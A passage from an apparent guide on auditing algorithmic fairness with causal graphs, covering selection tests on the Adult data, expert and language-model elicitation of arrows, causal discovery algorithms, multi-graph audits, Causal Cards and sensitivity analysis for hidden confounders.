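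Data from several branches, courts or hospitals can also show signs of hidden causes, and the causal-falsify *Algorithms* documentation describes a test for them. The test assumes that how people enter the mediator group and how they receive their outcomes vary independently from site to site. If this assumption is wrong, the test may fail even when there are no hidden causes.

Time order helps determine the direction of arrows. The graphs x → m → y and x ← m ← y both imply that x and y are independent given m, so independence tests cannot distinguish them, but the dates of the events often can. Dates cannot rule out a hidden cause, because it may have acted before any event in the data.

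### The selection test on the Adult data

Fawkes and colleagues found another use for outside information, which is to test how people came to be in a dataset. Even if birth sex is as good as randomly assigned in the whole population, it may not be in the dataset, because sex can affect who is included.

Let S be 1 for people in the dataset and X be their recorded characteristics, with A = 1 for women. A model that treats sex as randomly assigned within the file cannot give correct counterfactuals if, for some characteristics x that women in the population have,

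P(S = 1 | X = x, A = 1) > [P(A = 1 | S = 1) × P(A = 0)] / [P(A = 0 | S = 1) × P(A = 1)]

By Bayes' rule, the right-hand side is the fraction of all women who are in the dataset divided by the fraction of all men who are. For sex to look random in the dataset, the chance of being selected as a woman divided by the chance of being selected as a man must equal this ratio for every kind of person. So for people who would have characteristics x as women, the chance of being selected as men must be their chance of being selected as women divided by the ratio. The inequality holds when the result would exceed 100%.

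The Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, contains records of 48,842 people from a 1994 US census database. Only 33% are women, compared with 50.9% of the population, so the threshold is

(0.33 × 0.491) / (0.67 × 0.509) = 0.475

The dataset's compilers selected people by fixed rules, such as requiring positive working hours and an income above $100. A woman in the census database who met all the rules was included with probability 1. As a man, the same person would have needed an inclusion probability of about 2.1, which is impossible.

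Nabi and Shpitser, and separately Chiappa, had used the Adult dataset to demonstrate path-specific methods. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that the conditions guaranteeing identification do not hold in these experiments, so the usual identification argument cannot justify the published effects. A larger extract chosen by the same rules would not help. Their finding does not show that the effects are wrong, or how large any error would be.

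The test assumes that, in the general population, the true causal model has independent background factors and nothing causes sex or shares a hidden cause with it. The Adult calculation also assumes that the census database is representative of that population. Rejecting the assumption about the general population would not make the earlier analyses valid, because sex would then not be as good as random even before selection. Fawkes and colleagues do not apply the test to race, for which they consider the assumption unreasonable. They also warn that passing the test is not good evidence that the model fits.

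### Asking experts

When no test is available, the auditor has to rely on people who know how the decisions are made. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) asked two experts to work independently on a graph for credit decisions, proposing the direct causes of the outcome and labelling the arrows as admissible or not. The researchers settled disagreements by consulting supervisory guidance and Plečko and Bareinboim's work.

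They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.81 for whether an arrow was present and 0.74 for whether it was admissible. The instructions were therefore clear enough for two people to apply them similarly, but the arrows could still be wrong, since experts with the same training can make the same mistake. Binkyte and colleagues warn that experts may hold biased assumptions, and a lender's own staff may hesitate to suggest a direct arrow from sex to refusal.

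Kareem and Çeliktaş also show how much a shared mistake could distort an audit. They simulated loan applicants with direct discrimination built in, and measured the share whose predicted decision changed when sex changed along the forbidden paths. The share was 43% with the correct graph, but 1.2% without the arrow from sex to the decision. Two experts who agreed that no such arrow existed would have cleared a lender that discriminated. Adding a false arrow changed the result much less, to 44.5%.

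An auditor should therefore ask experts to justify each arrow they leave out, and to do so before they see any results. For each mediator, the auditor should also ask what else could affect both it and the outcome. Former applicants or patients may know of causes that the institution's staff have never noticed.

### Asking language models

Researchers have begun to use language models for parts of this work. *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) uses one to evaluate several causal discovery algorithms, which each infer a graph from data. The model gives each algorithm a weight from 0 to 10, with a brief reason.

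Other studies ask models to propose the arrows. For *C²DLM* (2025), two people with science and engineering degrees checked causal graphs that a model had drawn for text problems, and rated them about 93% accurate. The raters had no reference answer, so the score measures whether the links seemed right to them. The model failed to produce two of the graphs, 4% of the sample, so these could not be scored.

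*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) compares the judgements of open-weight models with six published graphs. The models judge one pair of variables at a time from language alone, without any data. The published graphs may reflect the choices of the experts who drew them, so an arrow counted as a model's error could be correct. Some models may also have been trained on text that included the graphs. A familiarity check flagged five model-dataset combinations, all involving the same graph.

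These studies test arrows between variables that someone has already named, but the most serious gap in an audit is often a cause that nobody has thought of. A language model could still help by suggesting candidates. In the Berkeley case, it might suggest state of residence, as Kruskal did, but the auditor would need records of where applicants lived to find out whether residence mattered.

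## Repeating the audit under several graphs and reporting the result

After testing the graph and consulting experts, an auditor will often still have several believable graphs. The simplest response is to run the audit under each one and see which results change:

1. List the arrows that informed people dispute, including two-headed arrows for suspected hidden causes.
2. Draw a graph for each combination of answers. Drop a graph only for a stated reason, such as a date that rules out an arrow or a failed independence test.
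3. Check whether the effect is identified in each remaining graph. If it is not, keep the graph and record that fact.
4. Estimate the effect under the other graphs from the same records, with the same baseline and statistical method, so that any difference comes from the graph.
5. Report every result with its sampling error.

The invented lender, whose approval rates differ by 17 percentage points, shows how this works. Suppose people dispute whether ethnicity affects where applicants live, and whether an unrecorded factor such as family wealth affects both occupation and approval. That gives four graphs:

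| Does ethnicity affect area? | Do occupation and approval share a hidden cause? | Direct part | Indirect part | Spurious part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −5 | −8 | −4 |
| Yes | No | −5 | −12 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Not identified | Not identified | −4 |
| Yes | Yes | Not identified | Not identified | 0 |

The direct part is −5 in the first two rows because the formula compares people with the same area and occupation in both. An auditor who dropped the last two rows because they give no number for the direct part would call the −5 robust after leaving out the only graphs under which the direct part might not be −5. Those rows still constrain the answer, since the direct and indirect parts must add up to −13 in the third and −17 in the fourth.

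### What causal discovery algorithms assume

Auditors cannot draw every possible graph, because even ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs without cycles (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025, *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*). Some auditors therefore use causal discovery algorithms to find graphs that fit the data. Four such algorithms are common in fairness research.

PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It removes a line if the two variables are independent given some of the others, then adds arrowheads where the pattern of independences reveals a collider. Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) looks for the graph with the best score, which rewards a close fit to the data and penalizes extra arrows. Both methods assume no cycles, hidden common causes or selection bias. They also assume that any independence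 between variables comes from the structure of the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel.

PC and GES often leave lines without arrowheads because several graphs can fit the data equally well. For example, A — M — Y stands for A → M → Y, A ← M ← Y and A ← M → Y, which all imply that A and Y are independent given M. The set of graphs that imply the same independences is called an equivalence class.

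LiNGAM gives every line a direction, but it needs linear equations, background factors that do not follow a bell curve, and no hidden common causes. Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, tested it on 100,000 simulated records of six variables. LiNGAM recovered the correct graph when the background factors were uniformly distributed but failed when they followed a bell curve. On the bell-curve data, the other three algorithms found the correct equivalence class but left three lines undirected, and more records would not have given those lines a direction.

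Only the fourth algorithm, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), is designed to allow hidden common causes. It works much like PC but can also draw two-headed arrows and partly directed lines. A partly directed line such as A o→ B means that B does not cause A, but A may cause B or the two may share a hidden cause.

FCI still cannot solve the main problem in a path-specific audit. If sex, department and admission are all related, as in the Berkeley graph, FCI connects every pair but cannot determine the direction of any edge without outside information such as time order.

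Even a line that FCI draws between sex and admission does not establish a direct effect. Suppose sex affects admission only through the choice of department, and department and admission share a hidden cause. Sex and admission are related among all applicants. They are also related within departments, because department is a collider, affected by both sex and the hidden cause. FCI keeps the line because neither comparison makes sex and admission independent. An auditor who read the line as A → Y would report that the committees discriminated by sex, even though they ignored it.

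Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2025), in *Causal graphs and fairness in machine learning*, found that adding the background knowledge usually available in fairness settings made learned graphs more accurate and improved the fairness assessments based on them.

### Two graphs for 299 heart patients

Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, compared all four algorithms on the records of 299 people with heart failure. The protected attribute was gender and the outcome was death. Working with a domain expert, they drew a graph with 27 links between 13 variables, and counted how many of these links each algorithm found, ignoring direction:

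| Algorithm | Expert's links found, out of 27 | Links not in the expert's graph |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 7 | 4 |
| FCI | 7 | 4 |
| GES | 6 | 1 |
| ICA-LiNGAM (a version of LiNGAM) | 10 | 3 |

Even the best algorithm missed 17 of the expert's links. With so few patients, an algorithm could easily miss weak relationships, though some of the expert's links may also be wrong.

The researchers then sorted the variables into the groups of the Standard Fairness Model and estimated the effects of gender under two of the graphs, the expert's and FCI's. The direct effect was −6.88% under the expert graph and +3.17% under the FCI graph. The indirect effect went from −4.48% to +5.03%, and the spurious effect was small and negative in both.

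These changes of sign are weak evidence that the graph matters. Under the expert graph, the direct and indirect effects had standard deviations above 39%, so the estimates could easily have had the opposite sign. Neither direct effect was distinguishable from zero. The standard deviations under the FCI graph were below 10%, but more precise estimates do not make the graph more likely to be correct.

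The change in which covariates counted as mediators is more informative. Only ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, was a mediator in both graphs, and its contribution fell from 3.59% to 2.41%. Every other covariate moved from the indirect to the spurious part under the FCI graph. This is the same kind of change as moving area from M to Z in the lending example, but for almost all the covariates at once. A doctor could judge whether it is plausible that gender affects none of the covariates that moved.

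The study cannot show which graph is closer to the truth. Nagesh and colleagues drew the benchmark graph from one expert and the medical literature after the data had been collected, and it contains cycles, which the algorithms do not allow. The researchers did not estimate effects under the GES or LiNGAM graphs, so the results do not cover the full range of effects across the four algorithms. Using the Standard Fairness Model also gives up FCI's main advantage, because the model cannot represent a hidden common cause of a mediator and the outcome.

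### Present, absent or unresolved

Larger datasets do not remove the disagreement. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, applied PC, GES and FCI to the Adult census data and looked for paths from protected attributes to income:

- PC drew an arrow from sex to income, along with indirect paths through marital status, family relationship, type of employer and working hours.
- GES also found a direct path from sex but no directed path from race.
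- FCI left the paths from race, sex and age unresolved. Among the attributes studied, only marital status had a fully directed path to income.

GES found no path from race, given these variables and settings. That result alone does not show that race has no effect on income, though an auditor who ran only GES might conclude so. Zanna and colleagues did not estimate the size of any effect or claim that the three graphs are equally credible. The selection rules that Fawkes and colleagues examined in the Adult data are a further reason to distrust PC and GES here.

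To make its result reproducible, an audit report should list the variables, the time order and the statistical cutoffs as well as the algorithm. Binkytė and colleagues had also run PC, GES and FCI on the Adult data, but with fewer variables and a time order that put age and sex first, and none of their three graphs had a direct arrow from sex to income.

On the COMPAS data, Binkytė and colleagues estimated how much the choice of graph changes the measured effects. The graphs produced by PC and FCI had a direct arrow from race to reoffending, but the one produced by GES did not. The total effect of race ranged from 5 percentage points, when age and sex were both confounders, to 12.5 when neither was.

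PC left the lines between race and age and between race and sex undirected, so the researchers tried the possible directions. With both arrows pointing away from race, the indirect effect through age and sex was 9.6 points against non-white defendants. Reversing only the arrow between race and age changed it to 6.4 points in their favour.

An auditor doesn't have to treat these two versions as equally good. Race does not change how old someone is, so it makes little sense to count age differences between the groups as an effect of race. Age does not cause race either, so the arrow from age to race stands in for an association with some outside source, such as which people end up in court. PC cannot represent such an association because it assumes no hidden causes or selection. Plečko and Bareinboim's template avoids the problem by treating age as a confounder.

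### Measuring how much the graphs disagree

Valério and colleagues turn the repeated audit into a standard procedure, Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty. It tests whether a classifier would give a person the same prediction if the protected attribute were different:

1. State what is already known, such as which variables come first and which arrows are impossible.
2. Draw many random samples from the training data, with replacement, and run a causal discovery algorithm on each. The researchers use one called BOSS, which searches for the ordering of the variables that gives the best-scoring graph.
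3. If a result contains undirected lines, list every graph it could stand for. Put all the graphs from all the samples into one collection.
4. Fit the equations for each graph, and use them to work out what each person's other characteristics would have been with a different value of A.
5. Run the classifier on the original and altered records, and count how many predictions change under each graph.
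6. Report the average share of changed predictions and the range that covers 95% of the graphs.

The procedure also measures disagreement between the graphs themselves. Let p be the share of graphs that contain a particular arrow. The entropy of that arrow is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An arrow's entropy, H, is zero if the arrow appears in every graph and highest if it appears in half of them. The entropy of the collection is the average of H / ln 2 over all arrows that appear at least once, so it lies between 0 and 1. H / ln 2 is 0.47 for an arrow found in 90% of the graphs and 1 for an arrow found in half of them.

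The first test used 1,000 simulated people with a protected attribute A and two other characteristics, X1 and X2. The table shows the results for logistic regression. The last two columns give the share of people with A = 0 and a negative prediction who would have received a positive one if A had been 1.

| Assumption | Entropy | Average share who switch | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 20.5% | 0–60.0% |
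| A comes before X1 and X2 | 0.37 | 57.9% | 50.0–66.7% |
| Further restrictions on the order | 0.15 | 57.6% | 50.0–62.6% |
| A does not directly affect X1 | 0.54 | 0.4% | 0–6.7% |
| A does not directly affect X2 | 0.83 | 18.4% | 0–59.2% |

With no assumptions, the audit's results are consistent with both a fair classifier and a very unfair one. Knowing that A comes first is enough to show substantial unfairness. But ruling out the arrow from A to X1 gives an even narrower range, close to zero. These two results contradict each other, so a narrow range shows only that the graphs allowed by an assumption give similar results, not that the assumption is correct.

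For COMPAS, Valério and colleagues required race, age and sex to come before criminal records and charges, and allowed no links among the three. These constraints reduced the entropy from 0.59 to 0.26. The researchers trained three classifiers without race as an input. Of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend, between 27% and 42%, depending on the classifier, would have been predicted to reoffend if they had been Black. For one classifier, the 95% range was 28.8% to 28.8%. This means only that the choice among the permitted graphs made no difference, not that the true figure is known that precisely.

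These figures include every path from race to the prediction. An auditor who allows the path through prior convictions, as Nabi and Shpitser did, would have to separate out that path before using the figures to measure forbidden influence.

In the Adult data, adding a time order increased the entropy from 0.50 to 0.67. The algorithm had assigned high confidence to some unrealistic arrows, and it assigned lower confidence to the plausible ones that remained. Yet the fairness results, which had pointed towards no discrimination with wide ranges, now showed unfairness to women with high confidence. Entropy over a whole graph can therefore rise while the answer to the fairness question becomes more certain, so an auditor should report both.

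The method assumes no hidden variables, so the ranges above don't account for hidden causes that link the classifier's inputs to one another or to the protected attribute.

### Every graph, or most of them?

The share of graphs that show no discrimination depends on how the auditor counts them, so a share of 80% does not mean an 80% probability of no discrimination. In the simulated example without assumptions, 100 random samples produced 327 graphs because some results contained undirected lines. Samples with more undirected lines contribute more graphs and so get more weight in the average, even though they leave more causal directions undetermined.

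Graphs in the same equivalence class imply the same independences, so the data cannot justify giving one more weight than another. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, note that any preference among them must come from subject knowledge or additional assumptions. They study recourse, advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision, and face the same choice between requiring success under every graph and accepting success under most.

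In one example, the data do not show whether a mortgage applicant's savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest advice to follow under each graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under either. In a test with 20 variables, relaxing the requirement that advice work under every graph increased the number of people offered advice from 341 to 436 out of 1,000, but reduced the number for whom it would work from 251 to 184.

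An auditor faces a similar trade-off. Requiring a finding to hold under every graph may leave few findings, but a finding that holds under most graphs can still be wrong under the true one. It is safer to report the result for each graph and explain which disputed arrow changes the result.

### When only part of the graph is known

Listing every graph in an equivalence class becomes impractical when there are many undirected lines, and it is sometimes unnecessary. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, sort variables by whether A affects them in every possible graph, in only some, or in none. A prediction that uses only variables unaffected by A satisfies counterfactual fairness.

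They also show that the uncertain group disappears if nothing in the graph can cause A. Any undirected line at A must then point away from it. For example, if sex — department — scholarship is undirected, the only possible graph is sex → department → scholarship, because both alternatives have an arrow into sex. An auditor can then tell which variables sex affects, even if some lines elsewhere remain undirected, but not how much influence travels along each path.

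In *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish allowed from forbidden paths. Their criterion requires that changing A make no difference to the prediction when the allowed variables are fixed at chosen values. For a construction job, an auditor would fix the strength score and check whether changing the applicant's sex changes the prediction. Like the controlled direct effect, this criterion neither requires cross-world independence nor divides the total effect into parts.

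Another approach is to calculate the best and worst cases. *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, by Su, Tan and colleagues, considers the different sets of variables that A might affect and reports the smallest and largest resulting unfairness. In a simulation with 20 variables, the ranges contained the true value for all four groups of people tested, but three of them also included zero. One of those three ran from −0.023 to 0.232 when the true value was 0.211, so an auditor could not have said whether the predictions were unfair to that group.

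Su and colleagues also built a prediction method on these ranges and tested it on graphs with missing or reversed arrows. Its accuracy and fairness declined less than those of two rival methods, and they attribute this to the method using only the part of the graph around A. Their tests on Adult and COMPAS are less informative about errors in the graph, because they used PC to learn an equivalence class and treated a randomly chosen graph from it as the truth. If the real process included a hidden cause, these tests could not reveal that the graph omitted it.

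An auditor can simplify the graph further by drawing arrows between groups of variables. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) uses a hiring example in which the groups are protected attributes, physical test scores, medical results and education. A graph of groups needs far fewer independence tests than a graph of individual variables. The paper's method finds the possible sets of variables to adjust for and trains the classifier to reduce unfairness under the worst of them. The grouping must not create a cycle, which would happen if one medical result affected education and education affected another medical result.

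An auditor may care only whether the arrow from A to Y exists. In *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2025) developed LD3 for this purpose. It looks for the direct causes of Y, then tests whether A is one of them. They applied it to predictions of reoffending and to liver transplant allocation, where the other methods they tried took between 46 and 5,870 times as long.

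LD3 requires the dataset to include every direct cause of the outcome Y, but it allows hidden causes that directly affect only other variables. A hidden common cause of M and Y is an unrecorded direct cause of Y, so the requirement rules out the hidden cause that matters most for a path-specific audit.

| Method | What it gives the auditor | Hidden common causes |
|---|---|---|
| PC and GES | One graph, often with undirected lines | Assumes none |
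| LiNGAM | One fully directed graph | Assumes none |
| FCI | One graph with several kinds of line | Allows them, but may leave paths unresolved |
| Valério and colleagues | A range of switch rates over many graphs | Assumes none |
| Zuo and colleagues (2022) | Variables that A does, does not or may affect | Assumes none |
| Zuo and colleagues (2024) | Predictions that limit influence outside the allowed variables | Assumes none |
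| Su and colleagues | Best and worst cases over undirected lines | Uses graphs that cannot show them |
| Chikahara | Predictions that limit unfairness in the worst case | Assumes none between features |
| Maasch and colleagues | A test for the arrow from A to Y | Allows them if they do not directly affect Y |

Most of these methods therefore vary the arrows between recorded variables but leave out M ↔ Y, the arrow an auditor has most reason to worry about. Agreement between the methods is not evidence against a hidden common cause of M and Y. The auditor has to add that arrow by hand, as in the lending example.

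### Missing arrows and extra arrows

In a simulation by Kareem and Çeliktaş, a lender approved 45.0% of men and 16.3% of women. Leaving out the arrow from sex to the decision reduced the measured harm from 0.430 to 0.012. The correct graph also gave a harm of 0.012 for a lender whose decisions did not depend on sex, so the incorrect graph made the first lender look no more harmful than the second by this measure.

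This happens because leaving out an arrow sets an effect to zero regardless of the data. An extra arrow only allows an effect, and the fitted model can still estimate it as close to zero, so adding a false arrow changed the result only slightly, to 0.445. However, Kareem and Çeliktaş do not specify which arrow they added, and some extra arrows distort the result much more.

A false arrow from A to Y is harmless only if the data would show that its effect is zero. In the example based on Kruskal's objection, committees ignored sex, but department and admission shared a hidden cause. An auditor who included A → Y and left out M ↔ Y would estimate a direct effect of −8 percentage points. The bias from the hidden cause would appear as a direct effect of sex, and the auditor would mistake it for discrimination.

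An extra arrow can also turn a confounder into a mediator, as ethnicity → area does in the lending example. A false two-headed arrow can make an identified effect look impossible to compute. In a small dataset, each additional arrow makes the results less precise because there is more to estimate.

When people disagree about whether a graph should have a direct arrow from a protected attribute to a decision, it is usually better to include the arrow and estimate the size of the effect from the data. The auditor should also report how the result would change if a hidden cause affected both the mediator and the decision.

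Kareem and Çeliktaş did part of this by adding an artificial hidden cause to their model at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and recalculating the harm each time. For the discriminating lender, the lower end of the 95% interval never fell below about 0.21, far above their compliance limit of 0.05. They repeated this on the German Credit data, which cover 1,000 applicants. With a direct arrow from sex to the decision, the measured harm was 0.204, and the lower end of the interval stayed at or above 0.172.

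These checks keep the direct arrow in the graph, so they do not address the error that caused the drop to 0.012. It is also hard to judge whether a value of 1.5 represents a strong hidden cause, because nothing ties the number to a real factor such as family wealth.

Kareem and Çeliktaş compare the German Credit result with the difference in favourable prediction rates between men and women, which was only 0.087, and conclude that ordinary measures understate the harm. But their result counts every prediction that changes along a forbidden path, in either direction. The group difference is one approval rate minus the other, and it also includes influence along allowed paths, which may partly offset the direct effect.

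### Fixing the graph before the audit

An institution that sees the results first can choose the graph that makes it look best. It could remove an inconvenient arrow, or reclassify a mediator as acceptable, and call the change a technical correction. Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that lenders publish a graph, with its paths labelled as allowed or forbidden, before they start using a model. Each decision record would then include a digital fingerprint of that graph, so an auditor could detect whether the lender had substituted another.

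This proves that the graph has not changed, but the graph could still be wrong. A lender could publish the graph without the direct arrow and get the reassuring figure of 0.012, and every fingerprint would match. It is therefore better to fix all the disputed graphs in advance, along with the baseline, the labels and the reasons for excluding any alternatives. The auditor should also decide beforehand whether a finding must hold under every graph.

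When auditors later discover a real mistake, they should publish a new version with a date and a reason, and report the results under both versions. This allows necessary corrections under a rule meant to prevent changes made for convenience.

### Causal Cards and unresolved findings

Warnings in a technical appendix tend to disappear when someone summarizes the audit for a board or a regulator. Zanna and colleagues designed a short document, the Causal Card, to keep them attached to the result. It has six parts, which an auditor of the six Berkeley departments might fill in like this:

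| Part of the card | Possible entry for Berkeley |
|---|---|
| Decision and claim | Admissions in autumn 1973. Did committees treat women differently from men? |
| Graphs considered | Sex affects department and admission, and department affects admission. One graph adds a hidden cause of department and admission. |
| Assumptions and omissions | Nothing hidden affects sex. The file lacks state of residence and school courses. The first graph also needs cross-world independence. |
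| Stability | The total effect is −14.2 points under both graphs. The direct effect is +7.1 or about +0.1 under the first, depending on the baseline, and not identified under the second. |
| Status of the claim | Unresolved |
| Response | Request records of residence and courses. Do not certify the committees as fair or unfair on this evidence. |

Each claim has its own status, which can be stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. In this example, the total effect is stable across the two graphs, but the claim about the committees is unresolved. Zanna and colleagues enter "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" for their own Adult example because none of the paths they examined was fully directed in all three graphs.

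When auditors can report "unresolved" as a finding, they are not under pressure to choose a graph just because it gives an answer. If they report it, they should also explain what remains unknown, why it matters and what evidence could settle it.

An institution may still have to act before that evidence is available. If the possible harm is serious, the institution might restrict the system or send some decisions to a second reviewer. The card records this choice separately from the finding, so that readers don't mistake a decision to keep using the system for proof that it is fair.

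"Unresolved" is also open to abuse. Zanna and colleagues warn that institutions may play down uncertainty when they want a system approved and emphasize it when they want to delay fixing one. An outside reviewer can use the card to check for this, such as by asking why the auditor excluded a particular graph. Zanna and colleagues have not yet tested the cards with auditors or decision-makers, and they offer no general rule for deciding which graphs are plausible enough to include.

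## How strong a hidden common cause would have to be

An auditor who adds M ↔ Y to the graph can no longer compute the direct effect, but a weak hidden cause might change it only slightly. In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor assumes a strength for the hidden cause, recalculates the effect, and repeats this with stronger causes until the conclusion changes. The auditor then judges whether a cause that strong is believable. Statisticians developed these methods for mediation studies in medicine and the social sciences, and researchers have since adapted some of them to fairness measures.

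### A linear example

Suppose a hospital's surgeons give each patient a risk score, and patients with high scores are less likely to get an operation. A is 1 for minority patients, M is the number of missed appointments and Y is the score. Nothing hidden affects A, and the equations are linear (leaving out constants):

M = 0.5A + e_M

Y = cA + bM + e_Y

The errors e_M and e_Y stand for everything else that affects missed appointments and scores. The direct effect is c, and the indirect effect is 0.5b. A regression of Y on A and M gives coefficients of 0.10 on A and 0.40 on M. If the errors are unrelated, the direct effect is 0.10 and the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20.

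But frailty might make patients miss appointments and also raise their scores, which would link the errors. Let d be the average change in the outcome error for each unit of the mediator error:

e_Y = d × e_M + remainder

The remainder is unrelated to A and M. Since e_M = M − 0.5A, substituting gives

Y = (c − 0.5d)A + (b + d)M + remainder

The regression therefore estimates c − 0.5d and b + d instead of c and b. Setting these equal to 0.10 and 0.40 and rearranging gives

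direct effect = 0.10 + 0.5d

indirect effect = 0.20 − 0.5d

| d | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The hidden common cause changes how the total effect is divided between the direct and indirect effects, but doesn't change the total. The direct effect is zero at d = −0.2, and the indirect effect is zero at d = 0.4.

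The sign of d matters as much as its size. Frailty would make d positive, so the ordinary audit's 0.10 would understate the true direct effect. Only a hidden cause that pushes missed appointments and scores in opposite directions could produce the 0.10 when there is no direct effect. Youth might do this, if young patients miss more appointments because of work but are safer to operate on. An auditor with good reason to think d is positive can defend the finding of a direct effect without knowing how strong frailty's effects are. But d combines the effects of all the hidden causes, so the auditor has to argue that their net effect is positive, not just that frailty's is.

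### Using a correlation instead

It is hard to say whether a d of −0.2 is large, because d depends on the units of M and Y. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, use the correlation between e_M and e_Y, written ρ, which always lies between −1 and 1. If s_M is the standard deviation of the mediator error and s is that of the remainder, then

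ρ = d × s_M / √(d² × s_M² + s²)

With both standard deviations equal to 1, the direct effect in the hospital example is zero when ρ is about −0.20, and the indirect effect is zero when ρ is about 0.37. Imai and colleagues prove that the data place no limits on ρ, so even a linear model allows an indirect effect of any size unless the auditor limits ρ by some other argument.

They also translate ρ into the strength of a single hidden cause. ρ² equals the share of the mediator error's variance that the cause explains, multiplied by the share of the outcome error's variance that it explains. At ρ = −0.20, the product is about 0.04. A cause that explained 20% of each variance would be enough to remove the direct effect, as would one that explained 10% of one and 38% of the other.

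Their main example is an experiment in which people read a news story about a Ku Klux Klan rally that emphasized either free speech or public order. Readers of the public-order version seemed less tolerant of the Klan, partly because the story changed how much they cared about public order. The estimated indirect effect of −0.51 would stay negative unless ρ were below −0.68, though its confidence interval would include zero once ρ fell below −0.49. The researchers worried most about political ideology as a hidden cause, but they expected it to make ρ positive, in which case it could not reverse the result.

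Other results are much more fragile. *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes* (2026) examines whether Australian bushfires affect the supply of doctors by causing people to move. The estimated indirect effects reached zero at a ρ of about 0.10, so a hidden cause explaining a tenth of the remaining variance in both migration and doctor numbers would be enough to account for them. The confidence intervals included zero even assuming no hidden cause, so the evidence for an indirect effect was already weak.

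Linearity is a strong assumption for yes-or-no decisions such as admission. Imai and his colleagues have extended the method to yes-or-no outcomes, and the R package `mediation` implements it. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser, 2012) presents a sensitivity analysis that relies less on every statistical model being correct.

Under extra assumptions, the data can reveal b after all. Fulcher, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2018), in *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding*, use the fact that a mediator may vary more in one group than in the other. In the hospital example, each group's records satisfy

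covariance of M and Y = b × variance of M + contribution of the hidden cause

If the hidden cause contributes the same amount in both groups, subtracting one equation from the other removes it. Suppose the groups are equally large, the variance of M is 1 for majority patients and 2 for minority patients, and the covariances are 0.45 and 0.75. Then b is 0.30 instead of the 0.40 from the regression, and the direct and indirect effects are both 0.15. This method would fail if surgeons reacted more strongly to frailty in minority patients, and its estimates are very imprecise when the two variances are similar.

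### A hidden cause with two values

Tyler VanderWeele published a bias formula in 2010 that does not need linear equations. In its simplest form, the hidden cause U is either present (1) or absent (0), and A does not affect it. The auditor supplies two numbers:

- γ is the difference that U makes to the average outcome among people with A = 1 and the same value of M.
- λ is the share of people with U = 1 in the group with A = 1, minus the share in the group with A = 0, again at the same value of M.

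If these numbers are the same at every value of M, the correction is

true direct effect = estimated direct effect − γλ

true indirect effect = estimated indirect effect + γλ

The mediation formula needs this correction because it uses the outcomes of actual women in each department, and therefore their mix of U. It should use the mix among the men who chose that department. Changing the share with U = 1 by λ changes the average outcome by γλ.

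The formula gives the right answer in the example based on Kruskal's objection, where U is living in the state. In each department, the share of state residents was 20 percentage points lower among women than among men, so λ = −0.20. At the university that marked women down, residents were 40 points less likely to be admitted than nonresidents, so γ = −0.40 and γλ is +8 points. Subtracting this from the estimated direct effect of zero gives the true effect of −8 points. At the university that ignored sex, γ was +0.40, so γλ is −8 points, and subtracting it from the estimated −8 gives the true effect of zero.

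An auditor can easily choose the wrong λ. In that example, half of the men and half of the women lived in the state. An auditor who asked only whether women were less likely to be residents would set λ to zero and conclude that residence could not bias the result. The difference in residence appears only within departments, because sex and residence both affect who applies where. *Why Does Parental Divorce Lower Children’s Educational Attainment?* uses a product of this kind for both total and mediated effects. For mediated effects, it conditions both numbers on the mediator, so an auditor can't reuse a λ chosen for the total effect.

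Auditors usually try a grid of values for γ and λ, but they can also give these parameters a probability distribution. *BayesGmed*, an R package, does this for the strength of a binary hidden cause, treating every value between −δ and δ as equally likely. The results then include uncertainty about the hidden cause, but they depend on the auditor's choice of δ.

When γ and λ vary with the mediator M, the auditor has to guess both for every value of M, which means 24 guesses if M is a choice among 12 departments. The auditor then averages the product of γ and λ over the distribution of M in the group with A = 0.

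### A worst case from two ratios

Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, reduce the guesses to two and make no assumption about the form of the hidden cause, which can have many values or be several causes at once. Their method expresses effects as ratios. Suppose surgeons refuse 20% of majority patients, and the mediation formula gives a refusal rate of 30% for minority patients if they had the majority's attendance. The direct effect is then 30% / 20% = 1.5.

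The outcome ratio says how strongly the hidden cause affects refusals. It compares the highest and lowest refusal rates that different values of the cause could produce among minority patients with the same attendance. The imbalance ratio says how many times as common a value of the hidden cause can be among minority patients as among majority patients with the same attendance. Each is the largest such ratio at any level of attendance. The bounding factor is

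(outcome ratio × imbalance ratio) / (outcome ratio + imbalance ratio − 1)

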